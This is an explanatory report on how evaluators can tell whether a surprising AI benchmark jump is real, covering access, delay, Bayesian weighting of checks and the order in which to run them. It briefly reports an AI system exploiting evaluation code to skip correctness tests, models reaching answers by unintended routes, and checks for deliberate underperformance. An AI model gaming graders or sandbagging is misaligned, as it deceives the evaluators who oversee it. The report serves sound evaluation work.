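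**Reasoning traces** are the texts in which a model works through a problem before it answers. They can show whether a model that failed was unable to do the task, refused it or held back. They can also show that a model only appeared to succeed, because it recalled the answer or planned to fool the grader. The final answer alone may not reveal these differences.

Grey-box access lets an evaluator see some of a model's internal numbers, such as the probability it gave to each possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than a pass or fail, so the evaluator needs fewer runs for the same precision. They can also hint that a supposedly private task has leaked, if the model gives its exact wording a suspiciously high probability. Developers have a reason to withhold these probabilities, because outsiders can use them to work out a model's size and parts of its design. White-box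 access also allows fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that can bring out abilities that prompts do not.

The developer can search the training data for leaked tasks and compare checkpoints to see when the score rose. It also knows how much computing went into each test. An outsider has to use substitutes, such as rewording the tasks, which is a weaker test for leaks than searching the data, or using held-out tasks, which take far longer to prepare.

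Evaluators can learn some facts about a model far faster by asking the developer's staff than by running experiments to infer them, but outsiders usually can't verify the answers. For GPT-5, METR supplemented its tests with a checklist of assurances from OpenAI about the model and its training.

Charnock and colleagues suggest grey-box access and substantial information for releases with "significant capability jumps", and white-box access and comprehensive information for step-changes. This is sensible but hard to apply to an unconfirmed jump, because the evaluator needs the access to find out whether a jump occurred. Someone has to grant it based on the first suspicious score, when the developer may be the only one who has seen that score.

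### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models shows what much deeper access can add. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace. The assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included around fifteen interviews. According to METR's list, quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic shared benchmark scores for internal models, figures on training and computing, and forecasts for a future model.

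The scores for unreleased models changed the interpretation of the trend. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could still see a single step up at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that reading no longer fits once the internal models are included. METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Even evaluators with this much access could not estimate the acceleration precisely, but they had better evidence than anyone outside that it was more than a single step.

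The access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August the company publicly said AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. In the unpublished text that METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

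Some gaps remained. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it did not run any of the checks in the previous section on them. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. Because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, outsiders cannot repeat the analysis and have to take much of the reasoning on trust, though METR could say where a redaction mattered. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said of the arrangement that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

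METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. An evaluator in that position has some incentive to be lenient with the company, though METR did publish its complaint in this case.

Checking in this depth also took time. On 5 November, alongside the assessment, METR published a separate judgement on the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

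### Turning delay into capability growth

A model does not get more capable while a monitor checks it, but developers are meanwhile building better ones. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every $T$ months, a delay of $d$ months multiplies it by

$$g = 2^{d/T}.$$

METR's doubling time in November 2026 was 3.6 months, or about 110 days. At that rate, the length of tasks the best models can do grows by a factor of about 1.2 over the four weeks in the EU's Code of Practice, and by about 1.8 over three months. Models that could do 16-hour tasks at the start would reach 19-hour tasks after four weeks and 28-hour tasks after three months. The 113 days before METR's verdict on the July models were slightly longer than one doubling time.

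The last two columns below show how much the answer depends on the doubling time.

| Delay | $T$ = 3.6 months | $T$ = 7.2 months | $T$ = 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| 14 days | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.19 |
| 28 days | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.43 |
| 3 months | 1.78 | 1.33 | 3.17 |

The formula also gives the time available for checking. A monitor who is willing to let the time horizon grow by 10% before warning anyone has $T \log_2 1.1$, or about 15 days at the November rate, which is roughly how long one METR evaluation takes.

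ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time $T$ varied by less than 10%, which would keep the four-week factor between 1.17 and 1.22. But METR may have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR. A bigger worry is that the formula assumes the old trend continues, while the monitor is checking a model because it seems to have broken that trend. If the jump is real and marks the start of faster progress, $T$ is already too long, and growth during the delay will be greater than calculated. New models also come out at intervals, so growth over any four weeks could be zero or far more than 20%.

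The formula has another limit. Nguyen and Fithian found that the difficulty of a task for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Outside that range, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the time. The formula is therefore a better guide for today's long horizons than for the shorter ones of earlier models, at least up to the longest times for which METR has enough tasks.

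These checks don't measure danger, so a time horizon 1.2 times as long does not make a model 1.2 times as dangerous. Harm depends on which tasks the model can do, who can use it and which safeguards are in place. It may change very little for a long time, then a great deal once a model can complete some crucial step. METR, for example, found that the July models had plausibly crossed a capability threshold but that the catastrophic risk was low.

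After a long delay, the result may also describe a model that people no longer use. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. But the models dated from mid-2025. Between the end of September and 20 February, METR added eight newer models to its time-horizon chart, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Even if the time horizon doubled only every 7.2 months, it would have about doubled between the trial and its publication.

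The result is still useful as a baseline for later trials, and it is evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models gave novices a very large advantage. "No significant difference" doesn't rule out a modest advantage that a trial of 153 people was too small to detect. Using the result in February 2026 as reassurance about the models available then would be a mistake. A monitor deciding whether to warn about a new model can't wait for a trial of this kind, though the results of earlier trials may help.

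### Time and access for each check

For the invented benchmark, a tester who already has access could repeat the run, regrade the successes and read the transcripts within the three working days that the UK institute had for Claude Opus 4.6. In two weeks, the tester could also reword the tasks, rerun the earlier models and perhaps write a held-out set. Baselines for very long tasks fit into the EU's 20 business days only if the monitor has already written the tasks and found dozens of specialists. The times below are illustrative, except those for the time-horizon evaluation and the review inside the company, which come from METR's work. They exclude time spent negotiating access.

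| Check | Time | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the run once | 1 day | Public interface |
| Regrade the 30 successes by hand | 1 day | Saved results of the run |
| Have an AI read all 50 transcripts and a person read 10 | 2 days | Saved transcripts, ideally with reasoning traces |
| Search the training data for the tasks | 1–3 days | Training data (in practice, developer only) |
| Compare checkpoints | 2–3 days | Several saved versions of the model |
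| Rerun six earlier models with the new harness and budget | 2–4 days | Earlier models still in service, high rate limits |
| Run the tasks offline, then reworded | 3–5 days | Public interface |
| Test a version without refusals | 1–2 weeks | Developer's permission, filters switched off |
| Full time-horizon evaluation | at least 1–2 weeks | Interface with high rate limits and no data retention |
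| Write and run 50 held-out tasks | 2 weeks with ten writers | Interface with no data retention |
| Get two human baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks | 1–8 weeks, plus writing the tasks | None for the baselines, public interface for the model's runs |
| Review records and interview staff inside the company | 11 weeks | Employee-like access, subject to redaction |
| Run an uplift trial | several months | One unchanged version of the model throughout |

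## How far a passed check should raise confidence

A passed check is only worth something if an artefact would probably have failed it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the update. In odds form it is

$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{artefact} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{artefact})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{real})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{artefact})}.$$

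The odds of a real jump after the check equal the likelihood ratio times the odds before the check, which come from the base rate. Odds of $o$ correspond to a probability of $o/(1+o)$, so odds of 1 mean 50% and odds of 9 mean 90%.

### Three passes in the invented case

Suppose the monitor who saw 60% instead of 40% reads the transcripts, tests the model on held-out tasks, and has a second team independently replicate the evaluation. The pass rates below for these three checks are illustrative guesses.

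| Check | A real jump passes | An artefact passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Likelihood ratio of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript reading | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| Held-out tasks | 90% | 15% | 6 | 0.12 |
| Independent replication | 90% | 30% | 3 | 0.14 |

If half of all past jumps of this kind were real, the odds that a new one is real start at 1, and three passed checks raise them to $1.9 \times 6 \times 3 = 34.2$, a probability of 97%. If only one in ten was real, the odds start at 1/9 and rise to 3.8, a probability of 79%.

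| Evidence so far (illustrative) | 50% base rate | 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| The surprising score alone | 50% | 10% |
| Transcripts pass | 66% | 17% |
| Held-out tasks pass too | 92% | 56% |
| Replication passes too | 97% | 79% |

With the lower base rate, about one in five warnings issued after three passes will be false alarms. Passing these three checks justifies 90% confidence in the jump only if the base rate is at least 21%.

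Transcript reading looks like a poor check in these tables because a pass should raise confidence only a little. Half of all artefacts leave nothing that a reader notices. A failure cuts the odds that the jump is real by a factor of ten, because transcripts from a valid run rarely look suspicious.

### Where the pass rates come from

The monitor needs to define a "pass" before anyone sees the result. Suppose it uses 50 held-out tasks of the same difficulty as the old ones and requires at least 26 successes. A model with a true success rate of 60% will pass 90% of the time. If the true rate is still 40%, the model will pass 6% of the time, by luck. Raising that 6% to roughly the 15% in the table requires about one artefact in ten to survive the move to new tasks. An artefact caused by a faulty grader would survive if the same grader marks the new tasks.

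The check would also miss some leaks. *how to game the metr plot* points out that METR's data had only 14 tasks in the 1-to-4-hour range, where the best models of 2025 were, and that the tasks' topics were public. A developer could train a model on those topics, perhaps by accident, without seeing a private task.

The actual score is more informative than the word "pass". If the only possibilities are a true rate of 60% and a true rate of 40%, the likelihood ratio for $k$ successes out of 50 is

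$$L = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{k} \left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^{50-k} = 1.5^{\,2k-50}.$$

The likelihood ratio $L$ is 2.25 for 26 successes and 58 for 30. If one artefact in ten inflates the new score as it did the old one, the ratio becomes $L/(0.9 + 0.1L)$, which is 2 for 26 successes and about 9 for 30. It cannot exceed 10, even if the model solves every task. A monitor who multiplies the odds by 6 after a bare pass with 26 successes is therefore using a factor three times larger than the result supports.

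The 90% is probably also too high. The monitor flagged this model because its score was unusually high, and unusually high scores tend to include some good luck. If the true rate is 55%, a real jump passes the check only 72% of the time, and the likelihood ratio of a pass drops from 6 to a little under 5.

A replication should also allow for some difference from the original result, because the two will differ even if nothing is wrong. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured existing models, the models' time horizons changed. METR attributes most of the change to the new tasks and to chance, and only a small share to the new software that ran the tasks.

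### When two checks miss the same artefact

Multiplying the three ratios assumes that the checks' errors are independent. If an artefact that passes one check is more likely than other artefacts to pass the next, the product is too high.

Take the faulty grader again. Suppose it accounts for one artefact in ten, and that both the held-out test and the replication reuse it, so that this kind of artefact passes each of them 90% of the time. All other artefacts pass the held-out test 7% of the time and the replication 23% of the time. The averages are still 15% and 30%, exactly as in the table. But the share of artefacts that pass both checks is

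$$0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.067 \times 0.233 \approx 0.095,$$

and not $0.15 \times 0.3 = 0.045$. A real jump passes both with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, so the combined likelihood ratio is 8.5 instead of 18. With the transcripts included, three passes now give 94% at the 50% base rate and 64% at the 10% base rate. The fall from 97% to 94% looks harmless, but it doubles the chance of a false alarm.

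In this example, the faulty grader causes a tenth of the artefacts but about 85% of those that pass both checks. If it caused every artefact, the replication would leave confidence at 92% or 56%.

The second team can avoid this problem cheaply by grading by hand, which cost \$750 for 30 successes in the invented case. The faulty grader is then no more likely than other artefacts to cause a false pass in the replication. The two checks have a combined ratio of about 23, and three passes raise confidence to 83% at the 10% base rate, instead of 64%. A replication adds evidence by changing the parts that might be at fault, so a second team that downloads the same benchmark, harness and grader has mostly repeated the first run.

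Artefacts that no available check can detect also limit how far passed checks can raise confidence. Three independent passes give 97% confidence only if no more than about one artefact in 44 gets through all three checks. If one artefact in 20 is undetectable in this way, the combined likelihood ratio can't exceed 20, however many checks the monitor runs. At a 10% base rate, confidence then can't exceed 69%.

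### Four claims that shrank or vanished

In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced an AI system that wrote CUDA kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on Nvidia's chips. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reports the company's claim that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch, a standard toolkit for AI programming. Users on X tried the kernels, and one measured a threefold slowdown. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reports that Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, found a subtle bug in the code and noted that Sakana's two benchmark runs gave wildly different results. By Friday of that week, Sakana had published a postmortem. The system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it skip the test of whether its answers were correct.

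Outsiders exposed the artefact in days by running the code and reading it. A repeat run, the easiest check, could have given the company an even earlier hint if someone had taken the disagreement seriously. Not all of the results were bogus, and Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, still called some of them impressive.

The October 2025 claim about Erdős problems collapsed about as quickly. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists which are open. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that on 12 October Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI praised GPT-5 for literature search, because it had noticed that someone had solved one of the problems 20 years earlier. His colleague Mark Sellke then reported ten such problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president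 for science, described these results as "solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems". Olson (2025), *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, quotes his post, which he later deleted.

Bloom corrected him within days. Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes Bloom as saying that "open" on his site meant only "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". GPT-5 had found such papers, which is a useful ability but not the one announced. Reading the model's output would have exposed the mistake, since the output consisted of references. More benchmark runs would not have helped, because GPT-5 had produced the solutions and the mistake was in what people took "open" to mean.

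METR's correction of March 2026 was slower and subtler. The curve that METR fits for a model's chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}},$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) explains that its fitting procedure included a penalty on $\beta^2$, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For weak models this tended to lower the 50% time horizon. For strong models it raised the figure, hence the cut of up to 20% in recent results. METR had posted the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February and corrected it on 3 March, 11 days later, but the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 had been up since December.

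No rerun or held-out task would have exposed this mistake, because nothing was wrong with the runs. Finding it required checking the statistics. Outsiders could have done that with the analysis code and raw data METR publishes, but publishing them helps only if someone checks them.

The jump became smaller but did not disappear. At the 3.6-month doubling time METR reported in November 2026, 20% is about five weeks of progress. It is also small compared with the uncertainty METR had already stated. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

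The most recent case shows why a monitor should count errors rather than results. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an internal model had solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day. One contained a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the other two relied on its construction. A reader who treated the three as separate confirmations of one another would have counted the same argument three times.

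Three manuscripts out of 722 is 0.4%, which barely weakens the claim that the model's mathematical ability had jumped. But that figure is a minimum, since OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs in some of them. Errors that surface in one day are probably easy to find, and the Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he suspected more would turn up.

### Smaller corrections, and a jump that held up

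On 6 March 2026, 17 days after releasing Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic lowered the model's reported score on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, from 74.72% to 74.01%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that an improved detector had found nine cases, missed by the first detector, in which the model reached the answer by an unintended route. This is direct evidence that automated transcript review can pass runs it should flag. However, the missed cases changed the score by less than one percentage point, which is too little to explain an unexpected 20-point jump.

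Another correction, to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, concerns leaked tasks. The card at first stated that Anthropic had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles, but it had trained on a reshuffled mixture that included the public test set. Anthropic replaced a chart of public-set scores with scores on a semi-private set, on which it had not trained. A high score on the public set would have had a likelihood ratio close to 1 as a check for leaks, because the model would do well there whether or not it could solve new puzzles.

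Some capability jumps hold up when checked. hugobowne, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, summarises a test in which Anthropic removed SWE-bench tasks whose solutions Claude Mythos Preview might have memorised. The model kept a substantial lead over Claude Opus 4.6 however strict the filter was. This clearly makes leaked tasks a less likely explanation for the lead. hugobowne concludes that it rules them out, which goes a little too far, because a filter removes only the memorised answers it can recognise.

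### There is no base rate to look up

All these cases became public because somebody checked them, and the failures attracted the most attention, so we can't use them to estimate what share of apparent jumps is real. No systematic base rate seems to exist, because nobody appears to keep a list of surprising scores and how each turned out.

Part of the problem is that companies report successes without saying how many problems they attempted. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten mathematical problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, each costing less than \$2,000. Willison (2026) noted that there was no news of how many other problems the company had spent \$2,000 on without a solution. More is known about the October release. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that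 OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on roughly 9% of them. But 9% is the model's success rate on hard problems, whereas a monitor's base rate would be the share of *announced* results that hold up. Nobody will know that share until mathematicians have worked through the manuscripts.

Even a good record of past claims would go out of date. Someone who concluded from the Erdős episode that claims that AI has solved open problems are nearly always hype would have started 2026 with a very low base rate, but less than a year later, such claims were true.

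The rate also depends on how many pairs of models and benchmarks the monitor follows. In the invented case, the monitor follows 200 pairs and sees about 0.7 flukes a month. If one real jump to 55% also occurs each month, and the monitor's bar of 30 tasks catches it 29% of the time, then about 30% of the apparent jumps are real. With 200 tasks per benchmark and a bar of 100, that share is about 65%. Both shares are illustrative and account only for luck, and every other kind of artefact would lower them.

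A monitor with no record of past apparent jumps should state the result for more than one base rate, as in the table above. If the decision to warn is the same at 10% and at 50%, the missing base rate doesn't matter much. If the decision differs, the monitor should say so and start logging apparent jumps, including the unremarkable ones.

### Asking the staff

A faster check is to ask people who have used the model. For example, if sixteen researchers each spend half an hour on a questionnaire at \$100 an hour, the survey costs \$800, and the answers could arrive within a day. Staff may also notice abilities and weaknesses that no benchmark covers.

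The best-documented example is Claude Opus 4.6. The model had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to decide whether the model could automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 met this threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the company's February 2026 report, found several faults in this evidence.

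The survey's key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most serious fault was that the lowest available answer, "Unlikely", covered every chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would all have chosen it, and the survey would have looked unanimous.

The survey's wording also favored ruling the capability out. The introduction presented the survey to staff as one of the main inputs for ruling the capability in or out, but the table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

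Five of the 16 respondents at first gave an answer other than "Unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Following up only the worrying answers, like regrading only a model's successes, can hardly make the result more worrying. A monitor should therefore give more weight to the first answers or question everyone again.

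METR also doubts that staff can judge this accurately, because developers in its own randomised trials were poor at estimating how much AI affected their work. It recommends using a larger sample and neutral wording, and letting respondents choose an option such as "below 1%" or give their own percentage. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, largely because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

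Anthropic used the survey to rule out a capability, whereas the monitor in the invented case wants to know whether a jump is real. The monitor would have reason to look closer if five of 16 respondents at first thought the threshold might be within reach. But the 16 answers would not be independent, because the respondents are colleagues who use the same tools and read the same internal messages. Suppose the survey as a whole would point to a jump 70% of the time if the jump is real and 35% of the time if it is an artefact. Its likelihood ratio is then 2, about the same as for clean transcripts. That illustrative figure seems about right for a well-worded survey, but too high if the respondents have already seen the surprising score.

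### Why a failed check is not proof of an artefact

With the pass rates above, a real jump passes all three checks 77% of the time ($0.95 \times 0.9 \times 0.9$), so nearly a quarter of real jumps will fail at least one.

Claude Opus 4.6 came close to being such a case. METR keeps most of its time-horizon tasks private. When METR left out the public ones, the 50% time horizons of most models moved by 5 to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Leaked tasks would produce this pattern. Almost all of the difference came from a few public research-engineering problems, including one that Opus 4.6 always solved and Opus 4.5 never had.

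METR nevertheless thinks the scores are legitimate. Anthropic said it had not trained on the tasks, and simple tests found no sign that the model had memorised them. The excluded problems all involve optimisation, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at, so leaving them out removed a type of task as well as a possible leak. This explanation is plausible, though it rests partly on Anthropic's word. A monitor therefore needs held-out tasks of the same type as the old ones, or a real jump may not show up.

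A model confirmed to have taken a shortcut may still have the ability being tested. Anthropic reports that its improved detector flagged 11 BrowseComp problems that Opus 4.6 had solved by unintended routes in a multi-agent setup. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the problems, the model still got eight right.

Weak elicitation is a more common reason for a real jump to fail. The second team may have a worse harness, a smaller budget, or a version of the model that refuses some of the tasks. Suppose these problems lower a real jump's chance of passing the held-out test from 90% to 60%. The likelihood ratio of a failure then rises from 0.12 to $0.4/0.85 = 0.47$. With the 50% base rate, if the transcripts and the replication both passed, a failure on the held-out tasks leaves the monitor 73% confident that the jump is real, compared with 40% if elicitation had been good.

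Before giving a failure full weight, the monitor should find out whether the model had a fair chance to succeed. METR checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens to finish. Anthropic looked for deliberate underperformance in its tests of dangerous capabilities for Opus 4.6. According to a company passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts for refusals, deliberate mistakes and half-hearted help. The sample included transcripts from a version of the model without the usual refusals.

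Running an older model on the same held-out tasks is another useful control. Suppose the new model scores 60% on the original benchmark but 45% on the held-out tasks. If an older model falls from 40% to 25%, the held-out tasks are probably harder, and the new model keeps its 20-point lead. If the older model stays at 40%, the lead shrinks to 5 points, and an artefact becomes the more likely explanation.

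## In what order to run the checks

A monitor that runs every check learns the same thing in any order, but order matters when an early failure could make the remaining checks unnecessary. Operations researchers solved the same problem for factory inspectors in 1960. Their rule is a good starting point, but it makes a monitor slowest when the jump is real.

### The cost-to-failure rule

Suppose the monitor runs the checks one at a time and stops at the first failure. Operations researchers call this testing a series system, which *Sequential Testing with Subadditive Costs* (2025) defines as a system that works only if all its components do. Let check $i$ cost $c_i$ and fail with probability $q_i$, independently of the other checks. The average cost is lowest if the checks run in rising order of

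$$\frac{c_i}{q_i}.$$

A check should come early if it takes little time and money or if it is likely to end the series.

To prove the rule, take two neighbouring checks, $i$ and $j$, and let $A$ be the probability that the series gets as far as this pair. With $i$ first, the pair adds $A(c_i + (1-q_i)c_j)$ to the average cost, because the monitor pays for $j$ only if $i$ passes. With $j$ first, it adds $A(c_j + (1-q_j)c_i)$. The first amount minus the second is

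$$A\,(c_i q_j - c_j q_i),$$

which is negative if $c_i/q_i < c_j/q_j$. Swapping the two has no effect on the checks before them. It has none on the later checks either, because the probability of passing both $i$ and $j$ is $(1-q_i)(1-q_j)$ in either order. Any order that breaks the rule has at least one neighbouring pair the wrong way round, and swapping that pair lowers the cost. Repeated swaps lead to the order given by the rule, so no other order is cheaper.

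Grieshop (1972), in *An Analysis of the System Effectiveness of a Sequential Manpower Training Model*, traces the problem to a 1959 paper by Price on acceptance inspection, in which an inspector tests an item until it fails a test or passes them all. Price calculated the cost of every possible order, of which there are 3,628,800 for ten tests. Mitten then proved that sorting by the ratio gives the same answer. Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues (2021), in *Time-critical testing and search problems*, credit Mitten (1960), Boothroyd (1960) and Kadane (1969) with finding the rule independently. In this literature, cost can also mean time. RAND's *Optimal Sequential Testing* orders the tests on a broken machine to minimise the expected delay.

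### Three checks in series

In the invented case, suppose that reading the transcripts takes 1 day with two people sharing them, the held-out test takes 5 days with 25 people writing two tasks each, and the independent replication takes 10 days. With the pass rates from the previous section and a 50% base rate, the ratios are as follows.

| Check (illustrative) | Days | Chance of failure | Days ÷ chance of failure | Same ratio if the jump is real | Same ratio if it is an artefact |
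|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript reading | 1 | 27.5% | 3.6 | 20 | 2 |
| Held-out tasks | 5 | 47.5% | 10.5 | 50 | 5.9 |
| Independent replication | 10 | 40% | 25 | 100 | 14 |

The monitor should therefore start with the transcripts and finish with the replication. The transcripts pass 72.5% of the time, and both they and the held-out tasks pass 46.5% of the time, so the average duration is

$$1 + 0.725 \times 5 + 0.465 \times 10 \approx 9.3 \text{ days}.$$

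The reverse order takes 13.4 days.

The proof does not strictly cover this case, because the checks are not independent. A model that passes the transcript check is more likely to have really jumped, and so more likely to pass the held-out test. If the checks were independent, both would pass only 38% of the time. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reports that finding the best order becomes NP-complete when test results can depend on each other arbitrarily, so no known method is fast for every large case.

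That is no obstacle with three checks, since a monitor can work out the time for all six orders, and the shortest is 9.3 days. A shortcut also works for longer lists. In the previous section's model, the checks are independent once we know whether the jump is real. The last two columns of the table give the same order whether or not the jump is real, so that order is best at any base rate. If the columns disagreed, the base rate would matter and the monitor would have to compare the orders directly.

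The order can change if the monitor counts money instead of days. Take the earlier prices of \$1,100 for the transcripts and \$41,000 for the held-out tasks, and suppose the replication takes 100 hours of work and costs \$10,000. The replication is then cheaper than the held-out test, so on money alone it should come before it. Running it earlier saves about \$6,500 on average but adds a day and a half, so it is worth doing only if a day of delay costs the monitor less than about \$4,400. A monitor who has never estimated the cost of delay in dollars can't apply the rule properly.

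### Why the rule is slow when the jump is real

The checks take 9.3 days on average. An artefact takes an average of 4.3 days because it usually fails early, while a real jump takes 14.3. Real jumps that the monitor wrongly drops after a failed check lower that second average, and a real jump that passes every check takes 16 days. If the monitor started all three checks at once, it would have every result after 10 days.

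So running the checks in series saves time mainly on artefacts, which need no warning. That works for an inspector whose job is to reject faulty goods quickly, because it doesn't matter much if the good items wait a little longer. For a monitor, the good items are real capability jumps, and their wait is the confirmation delay.

Short access windows are a better reason to avoid the six extra days than AI progress is. At METR's 110-day doubling time, the time horizon of the best models grows by only about 4% in six days. Of the pre-release tests with documented lengths listed earlier, only those of GPT-5 and, by METR's count, of o3 and o4-mini were long enough for the 16-day plan. The 10-day plan would also have fitted the windows for o1-mini and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Neither plan would have fitted the shortest window, which was three working days.

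Agnetis and colleagues show that if the aim is to minimise the cost of testing, a deadline is the only reason to run tests in parallel. Their model does not penalise delay itself, but the one in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 1999) does. Loch and colleagues study engineers looking for the best of several designs, and find that expensive tests favour working in series while slow tests favour working in parallel. Imperfect tests also favour working in parallel, because each result gives less guidance on what to test next. Searching for a good design is a different problem from checking one suspicious score, but the same considerations apply. Held-out tests and replications are slow and imperfect, and for a large developer or a government their expense is small compared with the harm from a late warning, which favours running them in parallel.

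### Why one failure should not end the series

In the classical problem, Agnetis and colleagues assume that tests never err and that one broken part means the machine is broken, so testing can stop at the first failure. Checks on a capability jump do err. Only 77% of real jumps pass all three, so a monitor who stops at the first failure discards the other 23%. Of 1,000 real jumps, 50 fail the transcript check, 95 then fail the held-out tasks and about 86 fail the replication.

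These failures deserve different responses. The table gives the probability that the jump is real after the first failure, if all earlier checks passed.

| First failure (illustrative) | 50% base rate | 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript reading | 9% | 1% |
| Held-out tasks | 18% | 2% |
| Independent replication | 62% | 15% |

At the 50% base rate, a monitor who drops the case after a failed replication is probably discarding a real jump, because the earlier passes, with a combined likelihood ratio of 11.4, outweigh the failure. Suspicious transcripts on the first day leave only a 9% chance that the jump is real, since no other evidence supports it yet. Even that may be too high to ignore if the capability is dangerous.

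*The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem*, by Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar, extends the factory version so that an item that fails a test can be reworked instead of rejected. The equivalent for a monitor is to find out why the check failed, repair the test if it was at fault, and run it again.

### A staged protocol

The cost-to-failure rule correctly puts reading the transcripts first, because this takes little effort and exposes half of all artefacts within a day. After that, a monitor should run the remaining checks in parallel. The timetable below uses the same illustrative durations.

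1. On day one, the monitor saves all the transcripts and results, asks the developer for whatever access the later checks will need, and lines up a second team and people to write tasks.
2. On the same day, it confirms which checkpoint produced the score, repeats the run, regrades the successes by hand and reads the transcripts. At the earlier prices this costs about \$2,000.
3. If these checks turn up nothing serious, the held-out test and the replication both start on day two.
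4. The held-out results arrive at the end of day 6 and the replication at the end of day 11. A failure in one does not stop the other.
5. Any failure leads to a short diagnosis with a fixed time limit. The monitor then updates its confidence, using the repaired result if there is one.

The monitor decides separately whether to issue a provisional warning while the slow checks are still running, and can use the new evidence that the protocol produces on days 1, 6 and 11.

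The next table compares the protocol's order with the alternatives. To keep the comparison simple, it covers only the original three checks and assumes a 50% base rate. Work on an artefact stops at the first check it fails, and every check that has started counts in full.

| Plan (illustrative) | Days for a real jump that passes everything | Average days for an artefact | Average bill |
|---|---|---|---|
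| One at a time, by days ÷ chance of failure | 16 | 4.3 | \$35,500 |
| All at once | 10 | 3.4 | \$52,100 |
| Transcripts first, then the other two together | 11 | 3.9 | \$38,100 |

The staged plan costs \$2,600 more than running the checks strictly one after another, and it saves five days when the jump is real. Starting every check on day one would save one more day but cost another \$14,000. That might be worth it for a monitor with a very short access window, but most monitors should wait a day for the transcripts.

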